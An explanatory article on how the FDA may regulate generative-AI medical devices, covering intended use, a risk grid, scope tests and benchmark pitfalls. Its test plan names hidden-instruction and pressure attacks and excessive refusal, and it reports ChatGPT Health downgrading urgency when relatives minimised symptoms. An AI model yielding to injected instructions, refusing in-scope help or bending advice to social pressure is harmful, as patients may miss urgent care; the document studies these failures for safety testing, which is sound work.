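An article in the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This gap matters more for language models, which may recommend one antibiotic on Monday and a different one on Tuesday for the same patient. In that case, either both were appropriate or at least one was wrong.

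The FDA made a smaller change for urgent decisions, moving them from the criterion about supporting a professional to the one about independent review. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two of the agency's staff, attribute the move to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, in their webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The move has little practical effect. The FDA can choose not to enforce its requirements for a tool that estimates a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event for a clinician, but the same tool stays under oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the agency for still not defining "time-critical" and for not addressing AI or tools for consumers.

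### Why a general chatbot can stay outside review

A public chatbot stays out of review because it falls outside the definition of a device, not because of the decision-support exclusion, which is considered later and does not cover advice to patients. The chatbot's developer promotes it for writing, programming and general questions, designs it for no particular medical task and offers it to everyone. A notice that the chatbot does not give medical advice is consistent with that evidence. On this reading, the fact that many people ask about their symptoms is evidence of how the public uses the chatbot, not of what the developer offers it for.

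The same notice would matter much less if the product looked medical in other respects. If the developer advertised a symptom checker and built a separate screen for it, the FDA could find a medical purpose in the claims and the design despite the notice. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that have concluded that their tools fall outside the agency's jurisdiction to reassess them, particularly patient-facing tools they call educational, but this advice is the law firm's forecast and not FDA policy.

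The law currently gives companies an odd incentive to offer a model for everything, because a company that precisely describes a narrow medical use takes on a burden of proof.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested how well instructions can keep a general-purpose model to non-device advice. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to follow the FDA's criteria for non-device decision support, then gave them clinical scenarios. The models' final answers met the criteria in preventive care scenarios, but in emergencies both models gave the kind of specific diagnostic or treatment direction that counts as a device function under the criteria.

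Those models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current products. The pattern may last longer, because being helpful can conflict with staying within a bounded use. Developers train models to be helpful, and someone in an emergency needs to be told directly what to do, not given a list of options. The "device-like" answer may well have been better for the patient. But a written instruction does not prove that a product has a bounded use. The company needs test results, especially from situations where that boundary is hardest to keep.

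### The FDA's two-axis grid

The discussion paper of August 2026 offers a way to grade the risk of a use once the maker has defined it. One axis is how far the function directs or takes action. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring describe four positions on the activity axis:

| Position | What the function does | Example |
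|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pointing to an action | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | Points the user towards a particular action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
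| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts with no clinician involved | Prescribing a drug without a clinician's review |

Risk rises along both axes, so a function can be high on one and still carry only moderate risk. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where an error can cause a fatal bleed. Risk also varies among functions that only inform. In the paper's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants an emergency department visit, or on how to adjust basal insulin, ranks high.

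Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison helps to show what the grid leaves out. For a function that gives advice, the expected harm per conversation is roughly

P(wrong output) × P(user acts on it, given that it is wrong) × severity of the harm

The activity axis is a proxy for the middle term, how often wrong outputs are acted on. In a hypothetical case where 2% of outputs are wrong and half of the users who receive them follow them, 1% of conversations end in a wrong action. With a fully autonomous function, which acts on all of its errors, the figure would be 2%. The grid omits the first term, the error rate. That is reasonable for a tool for deciding how much testing a device needs, but it means that a device's position on the grid describes what is at stake rather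 than how safe the device is.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. The agency does not want makers to lower their position on it by changing a few words. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

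Several other features could raise the risk. Patients may be less able than clinicians to recognize a wrong output, and generalists less able than specialists. Measurements are hard to check by eye, so the FDA is considering a higher position for measurement functions even when they don't direct any action. Conversations are particularly difficult because they can begin with general information and become more directive turn by turn, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. A tester who graded only the first reply would misclassify such a product.

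Arnold & Porter also caution that the grid and the decision-support exclusion do not match exactly, although both depend on whether the user can judge the output independently. A maker therefore cannot work out a product's legal status from its position on the grid. A cardiovascular risk score is the grid's standard example of non-directive information, but under the January guidance the same kind of score is a specific output that fails one of the exclusion's criteria. It avoids review only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against it.

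### Is placement on the grid clear enough?

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects that neither makers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. It agrees that a disclaimer should not make an output less directive, but complains that the FDA has not explained what does count. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also worries that companies would design around sharp boundaries instead of reducing the risk if a small difference in wording or design brought a much heavier burden.

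The Chamber represents device makers and foundation-model developers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but its objection can be tested against the example of a chatbot that explains blood test results to patients. Suppose a patient's potassium is 6.4 mmol/L, well above the normal range. The chatbot replies that potassium this high can disturb the heart's rhythm, that a damaged blood sample can also cause a high reading, and that people with this result usually have a repeat test the same day.

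On the activity axis, the reply is action-directing in substance because it concerns this patient's own result and names a specific action with a deadline. The maker could argue that the reply only explains a number, since it contains no instruction, but the FDA's published reasoning is enough to reject that argument. Two reviewers might disagree about how directive the reply is, but probably not about whether it is action-directing.

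The consequences axis is much less clear. The same chatbot will explain slightly low vitamin D, where a wrong answer does little harm, far more often than dangerous potassium levels. A reviewer could rate the function by its worst plausible case, its typical case or some average of the two, and each choice puts the product in a different part of the grid. The Chamber's objection is strongest here, and it applies to any product that covers many conditions, as language models are good at doing.

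The Chamber argues in its proposal that a tool should not count as riskier merely because its user is a patient, and that the FDA should consider how the tool's output leads to a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. This distinction is sensible when nothing is urgent, but it does not settle the case of a patient with a potassium of 6.4. A reply that left the matter for next month's appointment would be the dangerous one, because it did not tell the patient to act. The worst-case rule is the safer choice for a product that cannot identify in advance which of its users are in danger.

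### An example device and its intended use

Suppose a company applies to the FDA with a text assistant that tells adults with new symptoms whether to seek emergency care, same-day care or self-care. The product is hypothetical, but it performs one of the most obvious medical uses of a language model, and a wrong answer can kill. Its intended-use statement might read:

> The assistant is for adults aged 18 or over whose symptoms began within the past two weeks and who want to know how soon they need care. Users type their symptoms in English. The assistant asks follow-up questions, then gives one of three recommendations: get emergency care now, see a clinician today, or manage the symptoms at home. It also gives a short reason and lists the warning signs that would call for more urgent care. No clinician reviews the recommendation before the user reads it. The assistant does not tell users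 which condition they have, recommend or adjust prescription drugs, interpret images or test results, or monitor a condition that a clinician is already treating.

Each phrase determines some of the evidence the company needs. "Adults aged 18 or over" means that the test cases have to include 85-year-olds as well as 25-year-olds. "Typed English" includes the English of people who spell badly or learned the language late. Because no clinician reviews the recommendation, the company can't rely on one to catch errors. Testers can count results for the three recommendations, as they could for IDx-DR, but the follow-up questions and the reason are free text and can contain errors that the count won't show.

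The assistant does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion because it advises patients and deals with urgent decisions. The company might still avoid review under the FDA's separate policy on mobile medical apps, which the January guidance leaves in place. Under that policy, the agency leaves alone some low-risk software, including questionnaires that take users through their symptoms and recommend a type of health care facility. The company could argue that its assistant is a better version of such a questionnaire. The FDA might disagree because, as the herb-drug example suggests, a generative version of a low-risk app can produce advice that the fixed version never could. If the company applies for authorization, it does not have to rely on that argument.

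On the activity axis, the assistant is informational and action-directing. The FDA uses a recommendation to seek emergency care as its example of that position. On the consequences axis, the assistant belongs near the severe end, because a person with a heart attack or a stroke might follow a recommendation to stay at home. The company cannot choose a lower position on the grounds that most users will have sore throats and upset stomachs, because the assistant is meant to separate those users from the ones in danger.

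Sending too many people for urgent treatment can also cause harm. According to Hall Render, the harms the FDA sees include unnecessary care, anxiety, strain on resources and a gradual loss of trust. An assistant that sent everyone to the emergency department would be useless, even though it would never miss a heart attack.

### Tests that the assistant stays in scope

The discussion paper includes scope maintenance among its benchmark elements. According to Innolitics, the FDA would want to probe it with adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation, instructions hidden in the input and long conversations that drift, and would count excessive refusal as a failure too. For the example device, a test plan could look like this:

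| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested advice | Runs ordinary in-scope cases | The reply adds a diagnosis or a prescription drug that nobody asked for |
| Out-of-scope requests | Asks for an antibiotic, a reading of a blood test or advice about a child | The assistant does what the user asked |
| Drift | Starts with a new headache and moves, over many turns, towards which blood-pressure tablet to stop | Any turn crosses the boundary |
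| Pressure | Claims to be a doctor, pleads poverty or pastes in text with hidden instructions | The assistant gives way |
| Excessive refusal | Describes in-scope symptoms in slang, crudely or with irrelevant detail | The assistant declines to give a recommendation |
| Emergencies outside the scope | Reports that a child is struggling to breathe | The assistant declines without directing the user to emergency help |

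The test for unrequested advice should include the most cases. It checks whether a product goes beyond its intended use without being pushed to, as the visit summarizer did. This can happen in ordinary use, which probably makes up most conversations because hostile users are probably rare. If one ordinary conversation in 500 contained an unrequested diagnosis, a service with 100,000 such conversations a month would issue 200 unrequested diagnoses.

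Graders would need a rule for what counts as a diagnosis. "Chest tightness with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack, so call 911" names a disease, but only to explain the urgency, and people might be less likely to call without that explanation. "You are having a heart attack" states which condition the user has. The company could allow the first and forbid the second, provided that it writes the rule down before testing and has graders apply it independently to the same replies. If the graders often disagree, the rule is too vague to test and the company should rewrite the intended-use statement.

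The company also has to report failures to refuse and excessive refusals together, because reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose a strict version of the assistant answers only 5 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests but turns away 60 of 1,000 people with in-scope symptoms. A looser version answers 40 of the out-of-scope requests and turns away 10 people. If one in 20 of the people the strict version turns away has an emergency, 3 of every 1,000 people with in-scope symptoms need urgent care and get no recommendation. A report that counted only answers to out-of-scope requests would omit these cases and make the strict version look better.

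Ordinary software can enforce part of the boundary by restricting the final recommendation to the three permitted options and blocking any reply that contains the name of a prescription drug. But it cannot reliably detect every sentence that amounts to a diagnosis, or a reassuring explanation that contradicts the recommendation it accompanies. The company therefore has to run its scope tests on the complete product, with the filters on and the instructions it will use in service.

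## Testing when possible inputs cannot be listed

Once a company has shown that its product stays in scope, it still has to show that the product gives good advice within that scope. Testers can try only a tiny share of what people might type. According to Eglovitch, device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but the FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative devices.

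### How quickly the cases multiply

The hypothetical assistant sorts adults with new symptoms into emergency care, same-day care and self-care. If it had to deal with only 40 symptoms, each either present or absent, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at 1,000 cases a second would take about 35 years. This count excludes differences in age, other illnesses, medicines, how long each symptom has lasted and how patients word their symptoms. "Chest tightness", "an elephant sitting on me" and "bad heartburn, I think" can all describe the same heart attack, though the last includes a wrong diagnosis.

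Conversations multiply the number of cases again. If a patient could plausibly answer each question in five ways, a conversation of ten questions has 5¹⁰ paths, nearly 10 million, from a single opening message. Testers cannot list these paths in advance because the assistant chooses each question based on the last answer. They also cannot list every case for a product that accepts photographs, because lighting, angle, distance, focus and skin tone vary continuously.

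IDx-DR could not be tested on every possible retina either. It didn't need to be, because its trial drew patients from the kind of clinic that would use the device. Sampling works if the tester knows what population to sample from. The maker of a new chatbot often doesn't, because nobody has used the product yet and people may write to it differently from how they talk to a nurse. A correct answer is also weaker evidence about similar cases when a small change in wording can change the reply.

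### What a sample of cases can establish

If a tester draws n cases at random from the conversations a product will really have and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That bound is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. It is useful, but it applies to the average over all conversations, so there could still be a serious fault in some uncommon kind of case.

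The average depends on the case mix. If wₖ is the share of conversations of type k and eₖ is the error rate for that type, the overall error rate is

E = Σₖ wₖ eₖ

Suppose that 95% of the assistant's users have routine complaints, on which it errs 1% of the time, and 5% have emergencies, on which it errs 20% of the time. In 100,000 conversations:

| Case type | Conversations | Error rate | Errors |
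|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95,000 | 1% | 950 |
| Emergency | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.95% | 1,950 |

The company could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for a product that fails in one emergency out of five. Halving the routine error rate to 0.5% would raise overall accuracy to about 98.5%, but the product would still mishandle the same 1,000 emergencies.

The overall error rate also applies only to the setting where it was measured. If a hospital put the same assistant on its night line, where 15% of callers had emergencies, the rate would rise to 3.85% with no change to the software. A regulator therefore needs the error rate for each case type, so that anyone can calculate the overall rate for a new setting from its mix of cases.

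Random sampling is an inefficient way to estimate those rates. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 50 emergencies. If the assistant failed 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its emergency error rate would run from about 11% to 33%. Testers can get a more precise estimate by deliberately collecting more emergencies. If the assistant failed 100 out of 500, the interval would narrow to between 17% and 24%. Testers can then weight the results by how common each type of conversation is in practice.

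Someone still has to choose the types of case, and the average for one type can hide failures just as the overall average can. A 20% error rate on emergencies might mean that the assistant handles three-quarters of them perfectly and fails 80% of the rest. Splitting the types further soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions, four age groups, three levels of literacy and two sexes make 240 combinations, and at 300 cases each the test needs 72,000 cases. At some point the tester has to assume that good results on the tested cases carry over to untested ones.

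### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA's discussion paper tries to make that assumption respectable by testing abilities. A medical school cannot examine a student on every patient she will ever meet, and the agency considers it equally unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input to a device, as Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports. A maker would instead show competence in up to ten areas, which Innolitics lists from the paper:

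| Group | Element | What testers would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | Time taken to spot an emergency as symptoms unfold, false reassurance, too much or too little escalation |
| Safety | Staying in scope | Resistance to pressure, hidden instructions and drift, without excessive refusal |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is contested or outdated |
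| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and fidelity to the task | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, missed possible causes, settling on one cause too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
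| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Fit to the reader's health literacy, empathy, coercive language, encouragement of automation bias |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting safely | Noticing errors in tools, stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

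The maker would choose elements to suit the device's intended use and risk. The last element applies only to agentic devices, which carry out tasks in several steps, so the triage assistant could skip it. Its testing would still need to cover quantities, even though it prescribes nothing, because a user might type "my temperature is 39" without giving a unit. That is a fever in Celsius, but an assistant that assumed Fahrenheit would read it as a fatally low temperature.

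Averaging across elements can hide a low score, just as averaging across case types can. A device that scored 95% on eight elements and 60% on the ninth, recognizing danger, would average 91%. Each element needs its own pass mark, and recognizing danger probably needs the highest.

The benchmarks could be published tests or, according to the law firm WSGR, tests that a company develops for its own device. Published tests let reviewers compare products, while a company's own test can fit the intended use more closely. A sensible file for the triage assistant would contain both, because a published test is unlikely to match its exact population and three recommendations.

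The maker would have to run the benchmarks on the finished device, as patients or clinicians will use it. The foundation model's score alone would not be enough, because the seller's instructions, the documents the product retrieves, its filters and its interface all affect what the user reads. Suppose a foundation model correctly sends 95% of test emergencies to hospital. The seller then adds an instruction to keep replies calm and short, and a filter that removes the names of prescription drugs. The instruction might change "call an ambulance" to "consider getting checked", and the filter might delete the name of the blood thinner that made a head injury urgent. Neither fault would appear in the model developer's results. The additions can also help, for instance by blocking a wrong answer from the model, and only a test of the whole product would show their net effect.

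### Where the licensing idea came from

The FDA took the competency idea from proposals to treat clinical AI somewhat like a doctor. Eric Bressman and co-authors made an early version of the argument in 2025. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, they compared worries about hallucination and drifting performance with late nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors. Licensing was the answer then, and they suggested that a federal digital licensing board could play the same role for AI.

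Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, called existing device frameworks "ill equipped" to evaluate generative tools in clinical practice. They proposed oversight that resembles clinical training, with supervised practice and regular reassessment (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Patel used to run digital health at the FDA and is now a senior director at Google, which develops such tools and would gain from a more flexible route to market.

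A 2026 *JAMA* paper by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel covers a narrower group of systems, autonomous clinical AI, which decides on care "without per-case clinician review" (quoted by Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). They start from the shortage of doctors, which creates demand for such systems. According to Penn LDI, they endorse Bressman's approach and consider licensing particularly important for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised. The third work, by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, deals with AI agents, whose wide range of uses and freedom to act fit poorly with rules written for devices with a fixed purpose.

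According to Eglovitch, the FDA says two recent studies propose regulation modelled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The FDA borrowed that general sequence but has not proposed licensing anything. Devices would still need authorization for an intended use.

### Does passing an exam predict untested behaviour?

A generative tool works more like a clinician than like an ordinary device, according to an article from Penn LDI. This is plainly right in one respect, since both face cases that no examiner anticipated. But the analogy holds only if an exam score reflects a general ability, that ability carries over to untested cases, and supervised practice catches most of what the exam missed.

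There is some evidence that doctors' exam scores predict their performance in practice. In a *JAMA* study of newly trained hospital doctors in the United States (Gray and colleagues, 2024), patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam had a seven-day death rate 8% lower, in relative terms, than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training had no such association with deaths, which is a problem for anyone who relies on supervised practice to find what exams miss. But the 8% difference is modest, and all the doctors had completed medical school and residency, so the study cannot show how an untrained person with a good memory for exam questions would treat patients.

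A language model may answer medical questions correctly by recognizing familiar answers instead of working them out. Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". A test-taker who had worked out the right answer should notice its absence and choose the new option. Scores fell for all six models, by amounts ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, to 38 points for Llama 3.3, which does not. The study had no comparison group of doctors, who might also find the altered questions harder. The models are old now and the reasoning model lost least, so current models would probably lose less. Still, part of the original scores came from recognizing familiar answers, which does not help when a patient presents in an unfamiliar way.

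*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested the carry-over more directly by giving 31 models 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had sought a specialist's advice. Specialists rated how harmful each possible action would be. Models that did well on existing tests of medical knowledge and general ability tended to give safer advice, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.64. Those test scores accounted for around two-fifths (37% to 41%) of the variation in safety between models. The best models were safer than the generalist doctors in the study.

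An exam therefore predicts something about a model's untested behaviour, perhaps no less than it does for a doctor. The bigger difference between models and doctors is in the errors that the exam misses. Licensing exams leave out a great deal that examiners can take for granted in a doctor. For example, any doctor who can interpret a blood gas result will also notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. Examiners can't make such assumptions about a model, which may answer a specialist's question correctly and miss something obvious to a layperson.

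A second opinion often catches a doctor's mistake because doctors have different blind spots, but copies of one model share the same blind spots, so asking again may bring the same mistake. A fault that would harm a few of one doctor's patients can affect everyone who describes the same problem to the product.

A doctor answers a few hundred exam questions over a couple of days, whereas a company can test its model on 100,000 cases in a night, including disasters that no trainee could safely handle alone. A regulator should therefore keep the sequence used for doctors, an exam followed by supervision, but make the exam much longer and use most of the extra questions to test things that examiners of doctors never need to ask about. In an editorial on Bressman's proposal, Rittenberg (2025) likewise expects that any licensing system would have to evaluate a model's specific potential for harm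 before deployment, and that some central regulation would remain.

### The case for testing task by task

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to evaluate how a device performs defined tasks under its intended conditions of use, such as gathering relevant information, identifying treatment options, recognizing when to escalate, and responding to new information. For each task, the maker would report where the system is reliable, where it isn't, and what uncertainty remains. The Chamber rejects the language of competence altogether, arguing that a general finding of competence would suggest human-like abilities that nobody has shown.

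In practice the two approaches would produce similar tests, since several of the Chamber's tasks are on the FDA's list and the FDA would choose elements to fit the intended use. They differ over how much a device's test results count as evidence about what nobody tested. If an assistant does well on chest pain, headache and abdominal pain, those results are some evidence on the competency view that it will also handle back pain, while the stricter task-by-task view requires the company to test back pain or leave it out of the intended use.

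The stricter view is better for the triage assistant, because its task is narrow enough for the company to list the main complaints and because back pain can occasionally be a ruptured aorta. That approach does not work for a product that answers any question a doctor might ask, since its tasks cannot all be listed. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* quotes researchers who think generative tools can do so many tasks "as to seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". The maker of such a product has to rely partly on the model's general competence, and the regulator has to decide how much of this reliance to accept when a wrong answer could kill a patient.

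### HealthBench and its successor

The best-known public test of health conversations is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message for the model to answer. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for what a good reply should include or avoid, and gave each criterion a value between −10 and +10 points. The 262 doctors had practised in 60 countries and together wrote more than 48,000 criteria. A second language model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

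An invented example shows what such a score can hide. A man reports chest tightness and sweating, and the criteria are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Asks about breathlessness | +5 |
| Lists other warning signs | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Suggests waiting for an appointment | −8 |

A reply that met the three smaller positive criteria but never mentioned an ambulance would earn 14 of 24 points, or 58%. When OpenAI launched the benchmark, its best model, o3, averaged 60% across all the conversations. An average of 60% could mean that a model gives slightly incomplete advice to everyone or dangerous advice to a few. A regulator would need to see the results for the emergency criteria separately.

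Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI a year before the benchmark, scored 32% on the full set. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% in August 2025.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of chatbots for advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and three or more doctors worked on the scoring criteria for each. OpenAI also had specialists do the same tasks, with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4 scored higher inside OpenAI's product for clinicians than outside it, and its score inside the product also beat those of the specialists and every other model tested. The gap between the two GPT-5.4 scores is a good argument for the finished-device rule.

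OpenAI chose the conversations partly for difficulty, so those that were hard for its recent models are about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. In about a third of the set, doctors were deliberately trying to make the model fail. These choices make the benchmark better at separating strong models, but its score is not an error rate for ordinary clinical work. To get that rate, a tester would have to reweight the cases, as with the deliberately collected emergencies.

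### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested its triage advice in a study published in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians wrote 60 descriptions of patients, covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran each one in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. The researchers compared the 960 responses with the urgency that clinicians had assigned.

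ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies. It recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke and a severe allergic reaction, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. An average for all emergencies therefore makes the product look worse than it is for strokes and far better than it is for ketoacidosis.

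Reassurance from other people also affected the advice. In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation would change were almost 12 times as high when a friend or relative had minimized the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 37, but even the low end is a large effect. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, although the study was too small to rule one out.

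The 52% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health would miss real emergencies. The clinicians wrote the cases as a stress test, so difficult presentations are probably more common among them than among actual users. The 960 responses also come from only 60 clinical situations, and running one situation 16 times reveals more about that situation than about emergencies in general. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product, which can ask for more details over several messages. That is a fair objection to the 52% figure, but it is less persuasive about the failures themselves, because some worried people will send one message and act on the reply.

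Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's themes, and models did comparatively well on it when the benchmark launched. The two tests differ in cases, product and scoring, so their results don't contradict each other. But a regulator who had seen only the HealthBench result would have had little reason to suspect the other. Emergency cases for testing the triage assistant should therefore be written condition by condition, with several unobvious presentations of each, and a relative should say "it's probably nothing" in a good share of them.

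### How public benchmarks wear out

The FDA lists three weaknesses of public benchmarks, according to Innolitics: contamination, saturation and cases that don't represent real use.

Contamination means that the model met the test questions during training. If a share c of the questions leaked and the model always gets those right, a true accuracy of a appears as

(1 − c) × a + c

A model that is really 70% accurate scores 79% if 30% of the test questions leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. A product's seller often can't check for this, because even a model's developer can't know everything in its training data, a problem the FDA raised in its 2024 briefing. In one comparison, general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat two specialist medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, on a test that drew on exam questions and HealthBench. EMARKETER's *GPT,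 Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cautions that some of the lead could come from familiarity with the questions, since training data includes medical exams and OpenAI made HealthBench.

A benchmark can also lose its value without any leak. If a company keeps adjusting the model's instructions until its score on a public test goes up, it is fitting the product to those particular questions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes this as a general limitation of benchmarks, where performance on the chosen test set improves at the expense of performance elsewhere.

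A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. If two models score 97% and 98% on 500 questions, they differ by only five questions, which could be due to chance. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* reports that several medical tests have reached this point. A high score on a saturated test can still hide a dangerous weakness. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern a rare emergency, a model can fail all 20 and still score 98%.

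Unrepresentative cases are the hardest of the three weaknesses to fix. An exam question describes a patient in tidy clinical language, includes every relevant fact and has one right answer. Real users leave out relevant facts, include irrelevant ones, and may be asking on behalf of someone else. A model with perfect knowledge could still fail these users by not asking about the missing facts. Most of the original HealthBench conversations were also synthetic.

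### Private test sets and simulated patients

A private test set addresses contamination most directly. An independent body writes the cases, keeps them secret, runs the company's product on them, and reports only the scores for each case type. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is asking whether qualified third parties could maintain such data and carry out parts of the assessment. WSGR add that the agency points to two existing programmes as possible models, one that accredits testing laboratories and one that qualifies tools for developing devices.

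Test cases are harder to keep secret for a language model than for a retinal camera. If the product runs on the company's servers, the company could log every test question. The testing body would need an isolated copy of the product, a contract that forbids the company from keeping the data, or a steady supply of new cases.

Repeated attempts weaken even a secret test. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its product, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a test of 400 cases. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 points. If those chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 93% on average, and the company will seek authorization for that version. The testing body can prevent this by limiting attempts or using fresh cases for the final result.

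Simulated patients help make tests more representative and cover more of the paths a conversation can take. The tester gives a program a file the assistant can't see, containing a condition, a history and a manner of speaking, and the program plays the patient. One simulated patient might have ketoacidosis, open with "been throwing up since last night, so thirsty", and mention having diabetes only if the assistant asks about other illnesses. The tester can run this patient thousands of times with different ages, spelling and levels of worry, and measure how often the assistant asks. A fixed written case can't test this because it either states the diabetes or leaves it out.

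A patient simulated by a language model may be more articulate and cooperative than a frightened real patient. If the same foundation model plays the patient and powers the assistant, the two may also use similar vocabulary, making the simulated patient too easy for the assistant to interpret. According to WSGR, the FDA asks how companies should account for such differences between synthetic and real data. Testers can check for them by having the simulator play patients from real, anonymized conversations and comparing what the simulated patients volunteer, withhold and misunderstand with what the real patients did. If the simulated patients mention their diabetes unprompted twice as often as the real ones, the assistant's score on ketoacidosis is too high, and the tester has to correct the simulator before relying on it.

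## Outputs that vary for the same question

Testers often run each benchmark case once and record whether the product got it right, but a language model may answer the same case differently on the next run. At nine o'clock, the triage assistant might tell a man with chest tightness to call an ambulance, and at ten it might tell him to see a clinician that day. The software may have drawn different words at random, the server may have rounded its numbers differently, or the man may have changed a few words in his message. These causes need different remedies, so a company has to measure them separately.

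### Random sampling

In principle, developers can switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero. They can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that the software makes the same draws every time.

A company that rents a current model may have neither option. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud provider's. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Haiku 4.5, the oldest Claude model in the test, ran at zero.

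The models read documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether each FDA recommendation was satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. Suzuki sent each of 70 requests five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 combinations changed their verdict on at least one request. The least stable, GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure, changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 within a single day. Turning down the models' reasoning, where the services allowed it, made verdicts less stable in seven cases out of eight. Choosing one of three labels after reading a text is close in form to triage, although checking documents is not medical advice. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic alternative.

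### Rounding on the server

Temperature zero does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

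Answers to the same question vary because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The reply a patient receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

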